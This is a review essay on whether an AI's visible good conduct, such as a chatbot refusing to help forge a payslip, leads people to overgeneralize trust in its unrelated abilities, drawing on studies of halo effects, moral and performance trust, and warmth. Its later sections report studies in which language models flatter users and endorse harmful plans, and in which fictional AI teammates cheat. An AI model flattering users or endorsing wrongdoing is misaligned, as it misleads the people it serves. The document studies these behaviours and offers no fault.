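# Does Visible Good Conduct in a Few Cases Make People Trust AI Too Broadly?

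## What it means to trust an AI too broadly

Overgeneralized trust in artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when someone sees an AI system do one thing well and then trusts it to do another, even though the first is poor evidence about the second. Engineers and psychologists first studied trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and later in robots and chatbots. An autopilot has a narrow job, but a chatbot will edit a letter, plan a holiday and answer a medical question in one conversation, so anyone who has seen it handle one request has to guess how well it will handle the next.

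Suppose a woman applying to rent a flat asks a chatbot to help her forge a payslip. The chatbot declines and adds that a false document could get her into legal trouble. A few minutes later, she asks it how much of a painkiller she can safely take with her other medicines. It names a dose, and she takes it without reading the leaflet in the packet. The refusal is a *display*, a visible instance of good conduct by an AI system. The dose question is the *target task*, a later and unrelated task in which she must decide whether to rely on the system. The dose may well be right, but the question here is whether the refusal made her more willing to take it, and whether it gave her a good reason to.

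### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process controllers and similar equipment, gives one of the most widely cited definitions of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The woman with the painkiller meets both conditions, because she does not know the safe dose and a wrong one could hurt her. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust, which in her case is taking the tablets.

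Lee and See distinguish the attitude of trust from behaviour because other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore treat trust as the attitude in a sequence they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

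A more recent review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), adds a distinction at the start of that sequence between a system's actual trustworthiness, which is whatever makes it deserve trust, and its perceived trustworthiness, which is the impression a person forms of it, often from limited cues. For the painkiller question, the chatbot's actual trustworthiness depends on how accurate it is about taking this drug with these medicines, while its perceived trustworthiness depends on how accurate the woman thinks it is. A developer can work on the accuracy directly, but the woman may base her impression on things unrelated to accuracy.

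People's trust in a system doesn't always match their behaviour. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it, which Everett and colleagues connect with anxiety about new technology and high perceived risk. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their own judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. So "I don't really trust chatbots" is weak evidence that the speaker will check the leaflet. Taking the tablets is also imperfect evidence of trust, since she may have taken them because she was in pain and the pharmacy was shut. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that time pressure or social conformity can produce behaviour that only looks like trust.

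Some philosophers hold that people can't trust a machine and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair, because trust presupposes good will or a sense of commitment in the one trusted, and a machine has neither. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things one can trust, whether or not they are right to. Participants in one study found it natural to say that they trust "the AI" and unnatural to say that they trust the moon. If the philosophers are correct, the woman who credits her chatbot with good will is mistaken, but she can still act on that belief.

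### Performance trust and moral trust

Performance trust is the belief that a system is capable and dependable, while moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. The payslip refusal bears on moral trust, but the dose question calls for performance trust. Everett and colleagues stress that neither guarantees the other, since a system can be capable but deceptive, or well-behaved but often wrong. Moral trust requires only that the user judge the machine as though it had morals, whether or not it does.

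The distinction owes much to questionnaire research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they report that most people who were asked to sort words such as "skilled", "candid" and "kind" made at least four groups. When people rated an actual robot or person, their scores on the different subscales were much more closely related, with correlations often above .50. People can therefore distinguish competence from honesty as ideas and still rate one agent similarly on both.

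An earlier experiment found that judgments of a robot's ability and its ethics are also entangled when people respond to new information. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) analysed the answers of 759 people who read a short description of a robot at work, rated it, and then rated it again after learning that its behaviour had changed. In one version, a robot that picked out airport travellers for searches had followed most of the airport's procedures, but a month later it disregarded them. Ratings of "reliable" and "capable" tended to change together, as did ratings of "ethical" and "sincere". But no scale responded only to evidence about the quality it measured, and news about the robot's ethics also changed the capacity ratings.

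This could be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises judgements of unrelated traits. It could also be sensible, because when a security robot ignores procedures, its ethical lapse is partly a failure at its job. Refusing to forge a payslip has no such overlap with pharmacology, so the chatbot case is a harder test than the airport one.

### Calibration and specificity

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

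A person can be calibrated about a system as a whole and wrong about each of its parts, so calibration alone does not capture the trouble with the painkiller. Lee and See call the missing property functional specificity, the degree to which trust follows the capabilities of particular functions. When it is low, a person's trust reflects the system overall. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time about grammar and 65 per cent of the time about drug combinations, and a user who asks about both equally often expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time on either subject. Her expectation is correct on average, but she overtrusts the chatbot by 15 percentage points on drug combinations, where a wrong answer could put her in hospital.

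There is some evidence that people do expect AI to perform evenly across topics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how an AI system or another person would score on the same questions. They expected the AI to do better than people on average and to vary less from topic to topic. The study dates from January 2023, and expectations may have changed as the models have.

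People do not trust all AI equally, however. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people, who trusted AI built for healthcare more than generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They conclude that "do people trust AI?" is a badly formed question unless it specifies which AI and for what task. People can make such distinctions more easily between products than within one, where questions about a payslip and a painkiller are typed into the same box and answered in the same voice.

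### From a refusal to a swallowed tablet

For the refusal to end in misplaced reliance by way of the woman's beliefs, three things have to happen:

1. The display makes the system seem good.
2. Seeming good makes the system seem able.
3. Seeming able makes the user rely on it.

The middle step looks the strangest, but Lee and See's account suggests how a reasonable person might take it. They list three bases of trust: a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). People reason from one to another, using what they know of the designers' intent to guess at the process, and what they understand of the process to guess at performance. Our user might infer from the refusal that a conscientious company made this chatbot, that a conscientious company would test it on medical questions, and that the dose is therefore probably right. Each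 inference has some merit, but the case gets weaker with each one, since a company can put great care into refusals and much less into pharmacology.

A study can support one of these links without testing the others. Ullman and Malle's participants rated robots they had only read about, and never had to let a robot do anything. The results bear on whether seeming ethical makes a machine seem able, but not on whether anyone would act on that impression. An experiment that begins with a machine already performing well and counts how often people follow its advice measures reliance, but doesn't test whether good conduct started the process.

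A strong effect at one link does not guarantee a strong effect at the end of the chain. Suppose a refusal raises moral trust by one standard deviation, and each later link passes on half of the change that reaches it. Judged ability then rises by half a standard deviation and reliance by a quarter. Detecting an effect a quarter as large takes roughly sixteen times as many participants, so a study of modest size could easily find the effect on moral trust and miss the effect on behaviour. Reliance can also arise without these steps. People who follow advice from an AI they say they distrust are relying on it for some other reason, and a refusal might likewise make a user more compliant without changing her opinion of the chatbot's medical knowledge.

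The payslip case is an example of carry-over, in which beliefs formed in one place influence beliefs about another, here from conduct to ability. Carry-over can also occur between tasks, as when a user sees the chatbot correct her grammar and expects it to know drug doses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found carry-over between tasks in 240 people who used one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When people's belief in the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Carry-over can also occur between components or systems, as when the refusal comes from one company's chatbot and the user takes her medical question to a rival's.

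These inferences need separate evidence because they generalize in different ways. Grammar and pharmacology questions at least both test whether the system gives correct answers. Refusing to help with a forgery depends on what the system will agree to do, and a system may be very strict about that while knowing little. Extending trust to a rival company's chatbot means judging a different system altogether.

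### When generalizing becomes a mistake

Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset her beliefs at the start of each new task, because a system's accuracy can differ so much between tasks. That standard seems too strict. A full reset is right only if a system's accuracy at grammar tells the user nothing about its accuracy at travel planning, and two abilities of one system may well have a common cause. Carrying over a third of an earlier belief was therefore not obviously foolish, unless the participants knew that the experimenters had scripted the system's accuracy on each task.

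Users have little choice but to generalize, since nobody can try a chatbot on every question first. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do it. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that people who see one success will believe everything a model says. However, the questions came from tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the study shows how people generalize from one task to another, but not how seeing a model refuse a request affects their trust.

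The same paper illustrates how generalizing can go wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. A second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who correctly judges the first model gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. If she concludes that the second can do all of mathematics and divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers she gets will be wrong. Her inference would have been sound about a human student, but this model's abilities were not related in the way she assumed.

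Schlicker and colleagues supply terms for that mismatch. People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. A cue's relevance is how closely it tracks the quality in question, and its weight is how much it affects people's impression. A humanlike manner is their example of a cue that can have a lot of weight but little relevance, because a designer can give one to any system, good or bad.

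A cue's diagnostic value for a task is how much seeing it should change a rational observer's belief about that task. A chatbot's refusal to help with forgery has diagnostic value for drug doses only to the extent that chatbots that are accurate about doses refuse such requests more often than chatbots that are not. If nearly all chatbots refuse, the refusal barely helps to distinguish the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. Generalizing is an error when the user's belief changes more than this value justifies. A small rise in confidence after the refusal might be reasonable, but a large one would require evidence of a connection between refusing forgery and being accurate about doses.

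A bad inference does not always produce overtrust. Suppose the chatbot is right about 80 per cent of drug questions and the woman at first expected 50. If the refusal moves her to 70, she has read far too much into it but still trusts the chatbot less than its reliability warrants. If it moves her to 90, she has overgeneralized in the full sense, because a largely irrelevant display has raised her trust above the chatbot's real reliability. A woman who had expected 90 from the start would take the same tablets with the same confidence, but not because of the refusal. Researchers cannot tell which of these happened from her behaviour alone, so they would need to compare her with similar users who asked about the painkiller without ever having seen the chatbot refuse anything.

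## How moral conduct changes judgements of ability

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people who seem good also seem more able. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described how army officers rated their men separately on qualities including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Men who scored well on physique tended to score well on intelligence too, though a strong physique is poor evidence of intelligence. Thorndike thought the scores were correlated too strongly and too evenly for the men's real merits to explain. He concluded that officers judged each man as good or poor overall and let that judgement influence every rating, which he called a halo.

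Scores can be correlated for other reasons, so Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested the idea experimentally in 1977. They filmed a college lecturer with a foreign accent in two interviews, one warm and one cold, and showed each student one of them. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold interview believed instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

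Warmth describes a person's manner, though, and a warm person can still be dishonest. The woman in the payslip example saw her chatbot decline to do something wrong, so her case is closer to experiments in which people learn about someone's conduct and then judge that person's competence.

### Wrongdoers at work

Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, began by asking 98 online workers whether a man's private wrongdoing was relevant to his competence at his job. Of these, 96 per cent said that cheating on his spouse had no bearing on his competence as a doctor, and 82 per cent saw no connection in any of the three cases they considered.

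Other people did link conduct to ability when they rated specific men. In one experiment, 490 students read about three men and rated how good each was at his job, from 0 to 10. Some read that the men had behaved badly outside work, for instance by stealing from a shop. Others read that the men had behaved well, for instance by returning an expensive item that had fallen into a bag. Two control groups read about men who had failed or succeeded at learning a hobby such as swimming. The men who behaved badly averaged 4.57, compared with 6.29 for those who failed at a hobby. The men who behaved well averaged 7.40, compared with 6.63 for those who succeeded at one. Bad conduct therefore lowered ratings by 1.72 points, more than twice the 0.77 points that good conduct added.

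Another experiment by Stellar and Willer is closer to the case of a chatbot's honest admission. They gave 150 students a packet about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier study. In one version, two observers reported that he had cheated to win a prize. In another, the experimenter had made a mistake that would have given him all the answers, and he pointed it out without looking at them. In a third, the observers' comments were left blank. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the man's competence as a student and employee at 4.13 when he had cheated, 5.18 when he had been honest and 5.14 when there were no comments. The difference between the last two ratings could easily be due to chance.

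Stellar and Willer suggest that owning up didn't impress anyone because people already expect others not to cheat. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, a master's thesis on robots that let their partners down, gives a related explanation from research on trust between people. People assume that someone of high integrity never acts dishonestly, while someone of low integrity acts honestly or dishonestly as it suits them. They therefore take one dishonest act as proof of low integrity, but can't tell from one honest act which kind of person they are dealing with. If this holds for machines, one refusal will do little to improve a chatbot's moral reputation, and so little to make people trust its knowledge of medicines.

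Stellar and Willer also doubt that the damage done by cheating is purely a halo effect. On the classic account of that effect, a bad impression should lower ratings of every other quality by roughly the same amount. But news of the cheating lowered ratings of the man's teamwork and leadership more than ratings of his driving or written work, even after they controlled for how much each student liked him. They propose that people take wrongdoing as a sign of low social intelligence, meaning a poor understanding of other people and social rules, and count social intelligence as part of competence. In their last experiment, they presented some wrongdoers as highly socially intelligent, and wrongdoing no longer lowered ratings of those people's competence. A user who reasoned this way about a chatbot would take its good conduct as a sign that it could write a difficult letter tactfully, but would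 have much less reason to expect it to be accurate about drug doses.

Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair similarly reported in 2015 that people judged a company's products to perform better when they knew that the company gave to charity, even though the giving was unrelated to the product. This happened even when people could try the product themselves, such as by tasting a wine. The effect was weaker when they thought the company was acting out of self-interest. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's refusal should improve a user's opinion of its answers less if the user thinks the company behind it is only protecting itself from a lawsuit.

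### Does a moral machine seem more intelligent?

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on machines. It reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, all recruited in the United Kingdom. Myers and Everett mainly wanted to know whether the public assumes that a more intelligent machine is also more moral. Some writers on AI safety argue that it need not be, because a highly intelligent system can have almost any goals. Two of the main studies and two of the four pilots also tested the reverse inference, from morality to intelligence.

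In Study 1a, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Experts had tested the agent and found it "extremely high" or "very low" in either intelligence or morality, and participants were told to assume the experts were right. The researchers described intelligence as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems, and morality as making morally good decisions, caring about others, avoiding harm and knowing to do the right thing. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they thought the agent would be, answering one question for each (such as "How intelligent do you think OmegaAI is?") on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

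Study 1b used a before-and-after design with 739 people. Participants first rated an agent that was low in one of the two qualities. They then read about a breakthrough, in machine learning for OmegaAI and in medicine for Tom, that rapidly and drastically raised that quality, and they rated the agent again.

In both studies, participants rated the more moral agent as more intelligent, whether it was a person (Tom) or an AI (OmegaAI). In Study 1b, Tom's rated intelligence rose by 0.55 points when he became more moral, and OmegaAI's rose by 0.99. In Study 1a, the gap between the high-morality and low-morality versions was larger for Tom (1.43 points) than for OmegaAI (0.61), mostly because participants thought an immoral man particularly unintelligent. The two studies therefore don't establish whether people make this inference more strongly about machines than about people.

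Myers and Everett also report that a boost in morality raised rated intelligence more than a boost in intelligence raised rated morality. In the condition averages, this was true of Tom but not of OmegaAI. When Tom became more intelligent, his rated morality rose by 0.23 points, less than half as much as his rated intelligence rose when he became more moral. When OmegaAI became more intelligent, its rated morality rose by 1.11 points, slightly more than the 0.99 by which its rated intelligence rose after the moral breakthrough.

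Perceived danger did not always fall when trust rose. In Study 1b, OmegaAI's moral breakthrough raised its trustworthiness rating from 2.48 to 4.58 and lowered its dangerousness rating from 5.39 to 4.11. Its breakthrough in intelligence raised trustworthiness almost as much, from 2.49 to 4.29, but left dangerousness at about 4.5. A simple halo effect should have made the more intelligent machine seem safer too. Myers and Everett cite such uneven results as a reason to think that people hold particular beliefs about how morality and intelligence go together. Across all nine studies, greater intelligence raised perceived danger in some, lowered it in others and sometimes had no effect.

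The remaining main studies, 2a, 2b and 3, dealt only with the inference from intelligence to morality. In these studies, Myers and Everett redefined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, and separated knowing what is right from wanting to do it. Participants still expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In Study 2b, its score for moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51. In Study 3, participants said directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality, and they expected moral motivation to rise. Many people therefore seem to hold this belief openly, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's students denied being influenced at all.

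### From a moral character to a single good act

Being told that experts have certified a machine as extremely moral is very different from watching it refuse one request. The experts' verdict covers everything the machine does, and participants had to accept it as true, whereas users may explain a single refusal in several ways. The wording of the questions in these studies also encouraged participants to draw an inference. In the intelligence version of the Study 1a vignette, for example, participants had to say what they expected of OmegaAI "given" its high intelligence. As with Ullman and Malle's robots, nobody had to rely on OmegaAI for anything, so the results show only how able it seemed.

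Another difficulty is the starting point. Study 1a compared a very moral machine with a very immoral one, and Study 1b began with an immoral one. An ordinary chatbot user starts with neither. The two pilots began with a more ordinary machine, and the supplement to Myers and Everett gives the averages for all four studies:

| Study | OmegaAI at the start, or in the low version | Rated morality | Rated intelligence |
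|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot C | Comparable to current chatbots | 3.18 to 5.08 | 4.90 to 5.02 |
| Pilot D | No better than current models, sometimes worse | 2.49 to 4.67 | 2.84 to 4.42 |
| Study 1a | Very low in morality | 2.76 against 5.86 | 4.69 against 5.30 |
| Study 1b | Low in morality | 1.89 to 5.50 | 4.26 to 5.25 |

Pilot C is the closest of the four to the case of a familiar chatbot that turns out to be good. Participants' ratings of OmegaAI's intelligence barely changed, and the change was not statistically significant. However, their ratings of its intelligence compared with a human's rose from 0.03 to 0.67 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the result is mixed.

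Pilot D produced by far the largest rise in rated intelligence, but its wording may be responsible. Participants read that OmegaAI had struggled even with basic questions, and that the breakthrough had made it astoundingly better at considering moral problems and recognising which actions would avoid harm. That is close to saying it had become better at thinking. The Pilot C text put more weight on caring about people's welfare and making good decisions. OmegaAI's rating also started two points lower in Pilot D, so it had more room to rise.

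The table also allows a rough estimate of how much a single display of good conduct might affect judgements of intelligence. In Study 1a, rated intelligence differed by about a fifth as much as rated morality, and in Study 1b it rose by a little over a quarter as much. If the same proportions held, a refusal that made a chatbot seem half a point more moral would make it seem 0.10 to 0.14 points more intelligent on a seven-point scale. Using the proportion from Pilot C, the increase would be 0.03 points. These figures are for intelligence in general, but the woman with the painkiller needs to know about one drug.

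Myers and Everett suggest that future studies let people watch an AI behave instead of reading a description of it. An earlier experiment came closer to this by describing a single moral choice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) asked people to imagine a runaway train carrying four miners through a coal mine. A repairman could save them by switching the train to a side rail, where it would kill one other miner. He asked an assistant, who was a robot in some versions and a human in others, and was advised either to switch the train or to leave it alone.

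This one piece of advice had a large effect on judgements of ability. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated the robot's capability and reliability at 5.15 when it advised switching and 3.86 when it advised against it. The human assistant's scores differed much less, at 4.66 and 4.19. Across both kinds of assistant, the advice changed ratings of ability more than ratings of ethics and sincerity, even though the dilemma was moral.

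That 1.29-point gap can't be applied directly to chatbots. Starr and colleagues didn't test a robot that gave no advice, so they can't tell whether good advice raised the robot's rating or bad advice lowered it. They also excluded 38.9 per cent of the people who read about a robot, because those people rejected it as a meaningful target of blame. Those who remained may have been more willing than most to treat a machine as a moral agent. Advising on the train was also the robot's job at that moment, so anyone who thought its advice was wrong had a direct reason to call it less capable, as with Ullman and Malle's airport robot.

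### A cheat that looks powerful

Shank, Dew and Sajjad (2024), in *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and AIs on Teams*, found that cheating raised the perceived power of an AI more than that of a human, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if moral conduct made a machine seem able. In four studies, participants read about a team of two humans and two AIs that played chess, competed at video games or composed poetry. One member had a chance to cheat and either took it or did not, and participants rated how good, powerful and active that member seemed. Not cheating raised the perceived goodness of the human more than that of the AI.

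The result for goodness also matters for the first step, where people give moral credit for conduct. If they give a machine less credit than a person for the same restraint, its good behaviour has less effect on how able they think it is. They may give it less credit because they think a machine that plays fair is only following its programming, while a person had to resist temptation.

The result for power resembles the "evil genius hypothesis", which Stellar and Willer considered and rejected for people. According to this hypothesis, someone who ignores the rules may seem better at getting what they want. Cheating at chess against an alert opponent takes some cunning, and an AI that does it has shown that it can act outside its instructions. But power is different from competence at a job, and a person might well think a cheating AI is powerful and still refuse to let it prepare their tax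 return. Participants in Shank and colleagues' study rated their impressions of a fictional team and did not choose whether to entrust any work to the cheater.

### Selfish robots and clumsy robots

In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) began a line of experiments on whether a robot loses more trust by behaving unethically or by doing its work badly. That comparison is hard to make fairly, because a serious betrayal will hurt more than a small blunder simply because it is more serious.

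*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes a game in which a robot's performance failures and moral failures lose the team the same number of points. A person and a robot search a grid for hidden objects over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score. A red circle takes away 100, and a robot that collects one has merely performed badly. A pink triangle also takes 100 from the team but adds 100 to the robot's own score, so a robot that collects one has gained at its partner's expense. After each round, the person decides whether to add the robot's result to the team's score or discard it, and only then learns what the robot collected. Each decision therefore depends on what the robot did in earlier rounds, and it measures reliance as well as opinion.

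Trivedi and colleagues reported a preliminary result from about 100 online players, in which selfish behaviour had a significant effect on trust. Nagy describes a later study by Robinette and colleagues, in which people also hunted for gold coins with a robot teammate, that measured performance trust and moral trust separately. Poor performance did more damage to performance trust and selfishness did more damage to moral trust, but selfishness was the more serious failing overall. On this evidence, people distinguish fairly well between a robot's ability and its moral conduct.

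Nagy's own experiment gave more mixed results. People played a search game with a robot that repeatedly let them down, through either incompetence or a lack of integrity. The robot then apologised, denied the failure, explained itself, offered compensation or stayed silent. The lack of integrity damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than incompetence did. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), the published version, reports the same. But Nagy was surprised to find no difference between the two failings in their effect on performance trust.

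That null result may mean that the selfish robot's dishonesty lowered people's judgements of its skill. A robot that goes after pink triangles and gets them is good at searching, so people judging skill alone should rate it above a robot that blunders into red circles. Or people may have judged performance by what the robot did for the team, in which case both robots performed badly and deserved the same low rating. The game can't be used to separate these explanations, because the selfish robot misbehaved in the same task on which its performance was judged. A test of whether bad character alone lowers judged skill would need the robot to misbehave in one task and its partner to guess how well it does another.

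The robots' lapses are also better evidence of how people lose trust than of how they gain it. A robot that collected only gold stars was both honest and useful, so any trust it gained could have come from either quality.

### What would reconcile the results

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked people to rate different qualities. Job competence includes being useful to an employer, whereas power may benefit only the one who has it. People could therefore see an AI that cheats as more powerful but less competent, in which case Shank and colleagues' results would not contradict those of Myers and Everett. The danger ratings fit this account. People who thought a more intelligent OmegaAI more trustworthy did not think it less dangerous, perhaps because they kept in mind that a capable machine might use its abilities against them.

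The inference from conduct to ability looks strongest when a study compares good behaviour with bad, as in Study 1a or the coal mine, and much weaker when the comparison is neutral. Students rated Stellar and Willer's honest man barely more able than a man they knew nothing about, and OmegaAI gained little in Pilot C. However, the well-behaved men in Stellar and Willer's larger experiment scored higher than the successful hobbyists, and OmegaAI gained a great deal in Pilot D. The neutral comparison is still the relevant one for the woman with the painkiller, because without the refusal she would most likely have been using a chatbot that had done nothing memorable, rather than one she knew had behaved badly.

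People may also judge ability by how much skill the conduct seems to require, which would explain several of the exceptions. Pointing out an experimenter's mistake takes honesty but little skill, and it did not raise the man's rated competence. Weighing four lives against one takes judgement, and the robot's choice changed its capability rating by more than a point. Pilot D described OmegaAI as having better moral understanding, and its rated intelligence rose sharply. Cheating at chess takes guile, which would explain why a cheating AI seems powerful. The idea does not fit every result, because being faithful to a spouse takes no special skill either, yet it improved a man's job rating. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by holding the moral choice constant and varying how much thought it appears to involve.

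If it is right, a bare refusal would do little to make a chatbot seem knowledgeable, and a refusal with a well-informed explanation would do more. The chatbot in the payslip case gave such an explanation when it warned that a false document could get the woman into legal trouble. The warning showed some knowledge of the law, but she would still have to infer from it that the chatbot knew about medicine.

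## What warmth and flattery do to trust in a chatbot's answers

The chatbot in the payslip case could have said only "I can't help with that", or it could have sympathised with the strain of flat-hunting and wished the woman luck before refusing. The ethical act is the same either way, but only the second refusal is warm. A friendly manner suggests good intentions, but a chatbot could also be friendly while forging the payslip.

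Flattery is closer to bad conduct than to good, because a chatbot that tells a user she is right when she is wrong puts pleasing her ahead of the truth. Studies of warmth and flattery are still relevant to overgeneralized trust, because researchers have varied both in live conversations, asked people separately about the chatbot's morality and ability, and in some cases recorded whether people followed its answers.

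### A small bonus for a friendly manner

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared the effects of warmth and competence. In their study, 115 people, mostly of student age, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot about an assigned topic (biology, American history, healthy living or relationships). For 58 of these people, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence independently, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Each of the 58 met all nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

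On average, participants trusted the most competent chatbot about 2.3 points more than the least competent one, and the warmest chatbot about 0.6 points more than the coldest. A very warm chatbot that seemed incompetent would therefore get about 1.7 points less trust than a cold one that seemed highly competent.

Nearly all of the effect of warmth came from raising it from minimal to medium, which added 0.54 points. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.06 more, which could easily be chance. A chatbot may therefore lose some trust by being curt, but has little to gain from more enthusiasm once it is already pleasant.

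Kadambi and colleagues also tested whether the effect of warmth on trust depended on how competent the chatbot was. They found no sign of such an interaction (p = .900). Warmth seemed to add about as much trust when the answers were bad as when they were good, which is worrying for calibration. With only 58 people, however, the test could have missed a modest interaction.

Warmth also raised ratings of the chatbot's usefulness by about half a point, while competence raised them by 3 points. The increase from warmth could be a halo effect, since usefulness is close to ability. But the researchers' instructions covered the content of the replies as well as their tone, so a warm chatbot may really have given more useful advice about relationships.

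The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed it understood what the user was thinking or feeling, but did not detectably rise when it expressed the user's feelings as if it shared them. Working out what someone feels takes more skill than sympathising, so the result fits the idea that people infer ability from good conduct mainly when the conduct looks difficult.

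### Being told you are right

Researchers call a chatbot's flattery sycophancy and measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures, including agreement with false statements, support for a user's political views and support for the user's side in a personal conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how 11 language models respond to what users have done or plan to do. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test statements described harmful or dishonest plans, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. When the models took a clear position on such plans, they endorsed them 47 per cent of the time on average. The tests ran between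 March and August 2025, according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may behave differently.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had described on an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot on Malle and Ullman's trust scale, from 0 to 7, and how far they themselves had been in the right, from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference, in points, that the flattering reply made.

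| Experiment | Participants | Moral trust | Performance trust | Belief in being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +0.61 | +0.47 | +2.07 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed source also varied | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +1.55 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.45 | +0.43 | +1.03 |

Performance trust, meaning how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous participants judged the chatbot to be, rose almost as much as moral trust. Taking someone's side in a quarrel is poor evidence that a chatbot is meticulous, so flattery may have raised these ratings without good reason. But a person who is sure of being right has some reason to think better of an adviser who reaches the same verdict. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because participants judged the chatbot's ability by the same conversation in which it had flattered them. Participants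 also weren't asked how well it would answer a question about medicines.

In the first two experiments, the flattering reply excused behaviour that the forum had condemned, yet participants rated its source as more moral. People can therefore think well of a chatbot's morals without seeing it behave well. If the woman in the payslip case had felt justified in forging the document, she might also have trusted the morals of a chatbot that agreed with her.

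The size of these gains is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval. They considered a neutral reply but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore be trust that the critical chatbot lost. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, since participants discussing opinions rated an objective chatbot lower for respect than a standard chatbot and two sycophantic ones.

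The first experiment also varied the style of the replies, which were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, to separate the effects of warmth and flattery. Style had no detectable effect on performance trust or on people's belief that they were right. But flattery increased moral trust in the chatbot less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral.

Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 224 people. They trusted a chatbot that paid compliments less when it adapted its position to theirs, but trusted a neutral one more when it did so. Perhaps agreement looks insincere when it comes with compliments, and more like an independent judgment when the tone is sober. However, some of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair", although such descriptions were about as common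 for the critical one, according to the preprint.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person. These participants rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust than those who thought an AI had written it. Yet the effect of flattery on participants' belief that they were right did not detectably differ between the two groups. Those who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less but were apparently just as open to its influence.

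### Warning people about flattery

If a flattering chatbot influences people because they trust it, lowering their trust should weaken its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this in June 2026 with 2,610 people. Everyone used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict, and it took their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

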